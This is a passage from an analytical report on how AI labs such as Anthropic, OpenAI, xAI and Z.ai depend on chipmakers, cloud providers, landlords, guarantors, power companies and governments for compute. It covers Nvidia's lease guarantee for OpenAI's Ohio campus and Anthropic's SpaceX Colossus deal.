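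Owning data centers removes only some of a cloud partner's knowledge of the lab. A cloud company can see how many machines a lab rents from it and how that number changes, which is useful to a competitor planning its own data centers. It can't see how many machines the lab uses at a site that somebody else runs. But FTC staff found at least one contract that required the lab to share financial and performance information, and moving to another building wouldn't end that requirement.

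### How much of Anthropic's computing is its own?

Anthropic's own sites are a small part of its plans. In June 2026, The Star reported preliminary leases for a little over one gigawatt. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was also discussing a total of at least 10 gigawatts over several years. A lab that rented 10 gigawatts and controlled one more would control about 9 percent of its computing.

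The rented part has since grown faster. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* tracked agreements with SpaceX, Google and others. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, these agreements add up to 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025, on top of one to two gigawatts that Anthropic had reserved earlier. One gigawatt is about 6 percent of the combined total. If the talks with Stream Data Centers produce another full gigawatt, the share would be about 12 percent.

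These percentages could change a lot. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could connect only 5.9 to 9.6 of roughly 15 contracted gigawatts to particular sites. Nobody outside Anthropic and its suppliers can say who will run the rest, and some of the direct leases may already be counted in the total.

Measured in money, the share looks somewhat larger. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by its amended filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, which is about 14 percent of that total. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the totals in the filing overlap, so this is only a rough comparison. Money also doesn't measure control very well, since Anthropic could lease expensive chips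 for a building that another company operates.

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of the obligations in the November 2 filing. Anthropic also expects to get additional TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which it estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion and leaves out of its table of obligations. Including it raises the share to about 40 percent. Much of the rest goes to SpaceX and to more than a dozen smaller cloud providers and data center companies. So far, Anthropic has reduced its dependence on the hyperscalers more by finding other suppliers than by running its own sites.

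### Could a partner cut a lab off?

Some of the new suppliers can leave more easily than the old ones. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The notice period can begin in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. SpaceX might want the chips back for xAI's models.

At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month under these two agreements. If SpaceX gave notice as early as possible, Anthropic would lose the first part of this capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May. The Louisiana campus should start up around then, but its chips would cost $200 million a month, only about 6 percent of the SpaceX payments. The campus would replace somewhat more than 6 percent of the computing power, because short-term capacity is more expensive.

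Other suppliers might not fill the gap in time. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that somebody has the right to end. It expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. SpaceX is less likely to exit abruptly because it would lose a very large customer, but it could find other buyers as long as chips are scarce.

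Governments can threaten a lab's supply too. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. It also ended contracts with the company, according to Particle News.

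The designation could have done much more damage through Anthropic's partners than through the lost contracts. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in February 2026, he said no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, so if they had taken the announcement literally, each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could then have lost most of its computing within weeks.

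Google, Amazon and Microsoft all said that customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department. Google still agreed to its hosting deal in March and Amazon to its own in April, and Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft's minimum payments began in November as planned. The designation evidently put the partners under pressure, but there is no sign that it reduced the capacity they were willing to provide.

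The dispute has continued in court. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

Anthropic's own sites would have been little help if the cloud companies had cut it off in early 2026. The first facility under Anthropic Direct opened only that year, and one site can't replace three hyperscalers. Anthropic would also have lost sales through the partners' marketplaces. Owning a site also doesn't answer the legal argument. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and a lab that runs its own servers has, if anything, more influence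 over the models on them.

The case shows a weakness in relying on several hyperscalers. If one has a fire or raises its prices, the others can replace it, but a government that buys from all of them can threaten them all at once. A landlord or neocloud with no military business would be much harder to threaten in this way. Direct leases could therefore protect Anthropic somewhat from this pressure once they supply a larger share of its computing.

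## Whom does a lab with its own site still depend on?

A lab that leaves a cloud provider still depends on companies to design the chips, construct the building, lend the money and deliver the electricity. The provider used to deal with these suppliers. Now the lab negotiates with some of them itself and relies on its landlord to manage the others.

They differ in how quickly they could hurt the lab. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large site.

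| Supplier | What it could withhold | How soon the lab would feel it | Time to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker | New chips, spare parts, firmware and software updates | Months for parts, a year or two for new chips, at once if a serious flaw needs fixing | One to three years |
| Builder | A finished building | On the planned opening date | Several months to over a year |
| Operator | Technicians and guards | Within hours | Weeks to months |
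| Landlord | Permission to expand, or a new lease | Mostly when the lease ends | Two years or more |
| Lender or guarantor | Money for the next building | When construction should start | Months, if another is willing |
| Power company | Electricity | Seconds to hours, depending on the backup | Several years for a new connection |

Builders and lenders have most of their bargaining power over a lab before its site opens, but the chipmaker keeps its bargaining power for as long as the lab uses the building.

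### Chips

Buying chips frees a lab from one kind of pressure, because a chipmaker cannot switch off chips it has sold the way a cloud provider can switch off machines it rents out. Nvidia (2026), the largest maker of AI chips, says in its August quarterly report that it has no physical control of its products after a sale. If Nvidia refused to deal with a lab, the chips the lab already owned would keep working. Leased chips are less secure, because the leasing company can usually take them back if the lab stops paying.

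The lab would run short of spare parts first. At the Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing, the first 4.25 gigawatts will hold about 1.5 million chips, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. If 5 percent of them failed each year, OpenAI would need about 200 replacements a day. A warehouse of spares might last a few months, and after that the number of working chips would slowly fall.

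Losing access to new generations of chips would do more damage. A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, so the lab gets more computing mainly by installing chips that do more work per watt. If each generation doubled the work done per watt and the lab missed two generations, a competitor with the same power and the newest chips would have four times the lab's computing.

After signing the lease for its Ohio campus, OpenAI still has to keep buying chips from Nvidia. Nvidia expects to sell several generations of chips to the campus over 20 years, with each generation worth $150 billion to $200 billion. If OpenAI replaced all the chips every five years, it would spend $600 billion to $800 billion on them over that period.

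Switching to another chipmaker takes time, partly because the lab has to rewrite its software and partly because the alternatives come from the same few factories. Nvidia designs its chips, but foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that leasing chips instead of buying them doesn't avoid this limit or end the queues. Memory is also scarce, and a lab that leaves Nvidia will need memory that Nvidia hasn't already reserved. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, and $267 billion of this falls due by January 2029.

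Labs have a strong reason to design their own chips, since Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom. A lab that designs its own chip can write the firmware and decide when the next generation is ready. It still needs a foundry and memory suppliers, and it takes on the risk that the chip is late or slow.

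A lab also depends on its chipmaker for security for as long as it uses the chips. Each chip normally runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed with a secret key. This keeps attackers from installing their own version, but it also keeps the lab from fixing a flaw itself. If researchers published a serious flaw while the chipmaker was withholding updates in a dispute with the lab, the lab would have to switch the chips off or keep running them unprotected.

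A lab on good terms with its chipmaker still has to trust the firmware updates it gets. An attacker who stole the chipmaker's signing key, or recruited someone on its firmware team, could send malicious code to every customer at once. The lab can test each update on a few spare chips, but malicious code might stay inactive until it reaches a large cluster. An air gap would make it harder for the code to send data out.

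Governments could make this worse. Nvidia warns investors that the US government may require mechanisms that track chips, detect unauthorized use or locations, and slow or disable the chips in response. Nvidia thinks such mandates could introduce vulnerabilities, and it has said publicly that its current chips contain no such mechanisms. It has a commercial interest in opposing the idea, but the concern is reasonable, because a remote off switch would be an attractive target for a state that wanted to stop a rival's training run.

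A lab that fills its site with Google-designed TPUs depends on its chipmaker even more than one that uses Nvidia's chips. So many companies use Nvidia's chips that a lab can find used ones, hire engineers who know them and learn about flaws from other customers. Far fewer companies own TPUs, and Google maintains much of the software for them. Anthropic would have trouble getting parts or firmware for its Louisiana campus from anyone except Google, a competitor. But Google has good reasons to keep Anthropic supplied, including Anthropic's large minimum payments for cloud computing.

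### Buildings and power

A landlord has much less power over a running site. As long as the lab pays its rent, the landlord normally has to let it stay until the lease ends, even if another tenant offers more. The lab can also ask the landlord's lenders for a "non-disturbance" agreement, in which they promise to honor the lease if they take over the building. The landlord can demand more when the lab wants to expand or when the lease runs out. By then, moving would mean finding another building with as much electricity.

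The Ohio campus shows how much a lab depends on its landlord before a site opens. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years and control the equipment inside, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026). If SB Energy fell behind, OpenAI couldn't simply hire another builder, because SB Energy would still own the unfinished halls. OpenAI wouldn't owe rent for them, but it would get no computing from them either. OpenAI owns part of SB Energy, which may make the developer more responsive to it.

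Power is probably the hardest thing to replace. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio should be ready in 2028, mostly using existing power lines, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*. The rest of the campus needs new power plants, new transmission lines and environmental permits, and OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032. SB Energy and the local utility, AEP Ohio, will spend at least $4.2 billion on transmission. If the utility is two years late, OpenAI can't switch to another one to make up the delay.

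The US government will be one of OpenAI's most important suppliers there. It will own the gas plant, which Japan is financing under a trade deal, and part of the campus is on land leased from the Department of Energy. Officials may have no contractual right to cut off a tenant they dislike. Still, a lab in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon would be in a weaker position if the government also supplied its land and electricity.

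Gas generators, such as the 1.7 gigawatts Anthropic bought, let a lab open a site before the utility is ready to power it. The lab then needs a pipeline, a gas supplier, spare parts and an air pollution permit. Local politics can block any of these plans. The Next Web reports that more than 500 US jurisdictions ban or restrict data centers. In July, New York's governor put some state permits on hold for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). New York was one of the two states Anthropic named in its original $50 billion plan.

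### Why landlords want a guarantee

A data center landlord borrows much of the money for construction. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) cites sources who say SB Energy's debt will probably include project loans and perhaps bonds. With a typical project loan, the lender can collect only from the project itself. The rent has to repay the loan, so the lender wants to know whether the tenant will still be in business in 20 years.

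AI labs are poor tenants by this standard. Nvidia writes that many labs' businesses are growing faster than their finances and credit histories. They may have plenty of customers, but they lack the long record of stable profits that lenders look for.

A landlord that borrows $10 billion at 6 percent interest and repays it in equal yearly installments over 20 years pays about $870 million a year. If lenders want 9 percent because they doubt the tenant, the landlord pays about $1.1 billion a year and will try to pass the difference on as higher rent. Lenders with serious doubts won't lend at all.

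With a lease guarantee, a richer company promises to cover some or all of the loss if the lab stops paying. The lender can then judge the guarantor's credit instead of the lab's. OpenAI could not have leased the Ohio site on its own credit. The landlord agreed to sign "if and only if" Nvidia provided a guarantee, according to the form of the contract that Nvidia filed with its quarterly report.

Nvidia's guarantee covers OpenAI's leases for 4.25 gigawatts, in nine phases. It applies to defined parts of the lease and power payments but not to the chips. Each part takes effect only when its lease begins, so the guarantee doesn't protect anyone if a building isn't finished. Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia capped the total at $105 billion, well below the roughly $250 billion it had considered. The amount should shrink as OpenAI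 pays its rent.

### What the guarantor gets

Guarantors want something in return. Google is to receive about a fifth of the Texas project where it guarantees Anthropic's rent. According to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), Nvidia took warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) when it guaranteed leases for smaller cloud companies.

In Ohio, the contract requires the buildings covered by Nvidia's guarantee to use Nvidia's computing hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions that Nvidia hasn't published. OpenAI may not be able to install its own chip there, even if that chip turns out to be cheaper and faster. It might use the chip in the other half of the campus, but Nvidia has an option to extend its guarantee to that half as well.

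OpenAI and SB Energy also need Nvidia's written consent to change the lease or the power agreements. Nvidia could, for example, refuse to let OpenAI swap one building for a larger one.

One clause lets Nvidia's employees and agents enter the site during business hours, with written notice and subject to OpenAI's rights under the lease. They may inspect, repossess or remove any equipment that Nvidia owns there, but not equipment that OpenAI has bought. A company that backs a lease can therefore get a right to enter the building, which affects security, so a lab should read its guarantees as carefully as its contracts with technicians.

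### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

The contract sets out what would happen if OpenAI missed its payments or became insolvent:

1. SB Energy tells Nvidia about the missed payment. Nvidia may pay on OpenAI's behalf, in which case the lease continues.
2. If nobody fixes the problem and SB Energy intends to end the lease, it sends Nvidia a formal notice. Nvidia then has a set period to check the facts, and SB Energy can't end the lease in the meantime.
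3. Nvidia chooses what to do. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have the property sold, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while paying certain costs.
4. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

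If the guaranteed value of one phase is $10 billion and SB Energy finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia pays the $3 billion difference and can try to recover it from OpenAI.

State of AI doubts that OpenAI's promise to repay is worth much, because OpenAI would owe the money only after it had failed to pay its rent. It also argues that if OpenAI failed, it would probably be when few companies wanted a huge data center in rural Ohio. Nvidia replies that many kinds of customers use its chips, so another tenant could take over. Nvidia's answer works if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes while demand for AI stays strong. If demand collapsed generally, State of AI would probably be right, and Nvidia would also be losing chip sales.

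This arrangement gives OpenAI some protection. If OpenAI ran short of cash for a few months, Nvidia could pay the rent and keep OpenAI in the building, which would also protect Nvidia's chip sales. But if the trouble lasted, Nvidia could become the tenant of OpenAI's largest site or hand the site to a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI would need to erase its servers before anyone else took them over.

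The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating. Nvidia redacted parts of the contract it published, so it is unclear whether the restriction on chips would end too.

The Next Web describes Google's July arrangement for Anthropic as similar. If Google has the same right to step in, it could become the tenant of a campus that Anthropic leased so that it would rely less on companies like Google.

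### Colossus 1, a rival's data center

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that its users kept getting error messages, according to ServeTheHome. In May, it arranged to use Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by SpaceX, whose xAI division develops the competing Grok models.

In its stock market prospectus, SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic for Colossus 1 "Cloud Services Agreements" and describes them as access to computing capacity (quoted in Willison, 2026). News reports usually call the arrangement a lease, but it is closer to a cloud provider dedicating a campus to one customer. Anthropic has therefore added another cloud provider that, like Google and Amazon, builds its own AI models.

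Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. But according to SpaceX's prospectus, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, 90 days of payments came to about $3.75 billion, so less than a tenth of the total was guaranteed.

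A week later, Musk gave a different account, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said the lease was for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that the prospectus did not mention a six-month lease. Anthropic's own amended prospectus from November is a better guide to the current terms, and it rules out notice before January 2027.

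Ninety days is far too short to open a data center. OpenAI signed its Ohio lease in August 2026 and doesn't expect any computing there until 2028. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have to find existing capacity, probably at a hyperscaler.

SpaceX might well want the machines back. It can reclaim capacity if its own needs grow, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, and Musk had repeatedly criticized Anthropic before the deal. xAI has also been abrupt with its own customers. The night before the Anthropic deal became public, it told users of several Grok models that it would shut those models down in two weeks, according to Willison.

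SpaceX, however, has a financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Its AI division had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic's payments under the May agreements come to $3.75 billion a quarter.

The short notice also helps Anthropic, which can leave once its own sites open. By contrast, it has to pay Amazon until 2036 whether or not it uses the machines. Colossus 1 makes sense as a stopgap, particularly for serving customers, since Anthropic can move that work to other sites more easily than a training run. It would be a bad place for Anthropic's only copy of an unreleased model, because a competitor runs the building and can end the agreement at short notice.

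### The companies closest to self-sufficiency

Google, xAI and Z.ai each make much more of what they need than Anthropic or OpenAI does, but none of them makes everything.

| Company | What it controls | What it still buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Chip design, data centers, cloud and models | Chip manufacturing, memory, electricity and some rented computing |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Data centers and models | Nvidia's chips, firmware and software; fuel and electricity |
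| Z.ai | A reported one-gigawatt data center and its models | Chips from Chinese manufacturers, and electricity |

Google is in the strongest position. It designs its own chips, runs its own data centers, and decides which of its teams or customers get new chips first. It still rents computing from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The deal is conditional on SpaceX delivering 110,000 chips by the end of September 2026. Google would survive without them, but if even Google can't build fast enough, a lab with a few leased campuses will need rented computing for a long time.

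xAI had sites large enough to rent out, and that gave it customers and bargaining power. It has no comparable control over chips. If Nvidia had delivered late, SpaceX could have missed Google's deadline and lost the contract, even with a finished building and plenty of power.

James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai, a Chinese lab that the US government has blacklisted, has finished a one-gigawatt data center that contains only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Z.ai runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draw two kilowatts, one cluster uses only 2 percent of a gigawatt, so the site may still be mostly empty.

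Z.ai no longer needs Nvidia chips, so the US government can't disrupt its work by blocking shipments of them. This makes Z.ai less dependent on the United States, but it still depends as much on chipmakers. Its suppliers are now a few Chinese companies, which have many other customers and have themselves relied on foreign manufacturing equipment.

In *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa suggests testing independence by asking what still runs when a foreign supplier refuses to cooperate. He had governments in mind, but the test works for companies too. On the first day of a cutoff, all three companies' existing chips would still run. After two or three years without new chips, xAI would be far behind. Google could keep designing chips but would have nobody to make the best ones if it lost TSMC. Controlling the whole supply chain is even less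 feasible for a single company than for a country, and a February 2026 Brookings report that Brinsa cites considers it infeasible for almost any country.

### Are several suppliers better than one?

A lab could accept all of this and still prefer having its own site. If a guard company or a landlord demands too much, the lab can hire another guard company or put its next campus elsewhere. A hyperscaler that provides everything is much harder to replace. This is a good argument for builders, operators and landlords, because there are many of them and none is essential to every site.

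The argument is weaker for a single site, which needs all of its suppliers at once. Suppose a site has five essential suppliers, and each has a 3 percent chance per year of a failure that stops the site. If the risks are independent, the site has a 14 percent chance of stopping in a given year. Relying on a single cloud partner with a 5 percent chance of failing that year would be safer.

If the lab has three such sites with completely separate suppliers, it has a 37 percent chance of losing at least one in a given year but only a 0.3 percent chance of losing all three. If all three use the same chipmaker, the chance of losing all three rises tenfold, to about 3 percent. These percentages are invented, and a chipmaker's refusal would take months to stop a site. But a lab gains little protection from having three landlords if one company supplies the chips for all their buildings.

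Anthropic uses four families of chips, which protects it from a dispute with any one chipmaker. It is still exposed to a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, because all four chipmakers rely heavily on TSMC.

Google is the hardest case for the argument because it supplies Anthropic in several ways. It rents computing to Anthropic, designs the chips for the Louisiana campus, guarantees leases, owns shares in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers, while its Gemini models compete with Claude. If Anthropic moved work from Google's cloud to a campus with a Google guarantee and Google-designed chips, it would have a new landlord and more control over the servers, but it would still need Google to keep the site going.

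Google is unlikely to cut Anthropic off, since it would lose a huge customer and might have to cover the rent on the leases it guarantees. A smaller conflict is more plausible, such as Google giving its own researchers the newest TPUs six months before Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to consider its leases, cloud contracts and sales before objecting strongly. If its chipmaker and guarantor were separate companies, Anthropic could dispute its access to chips without worrying about its lease guarantees.

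Having more suppliers also can't protect a lab from its own government. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, Brinsa writes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Until the government lifted the order on June 30, Anthropic had the chips, buildings and electricity to run both models but couldn't offer them to customers.
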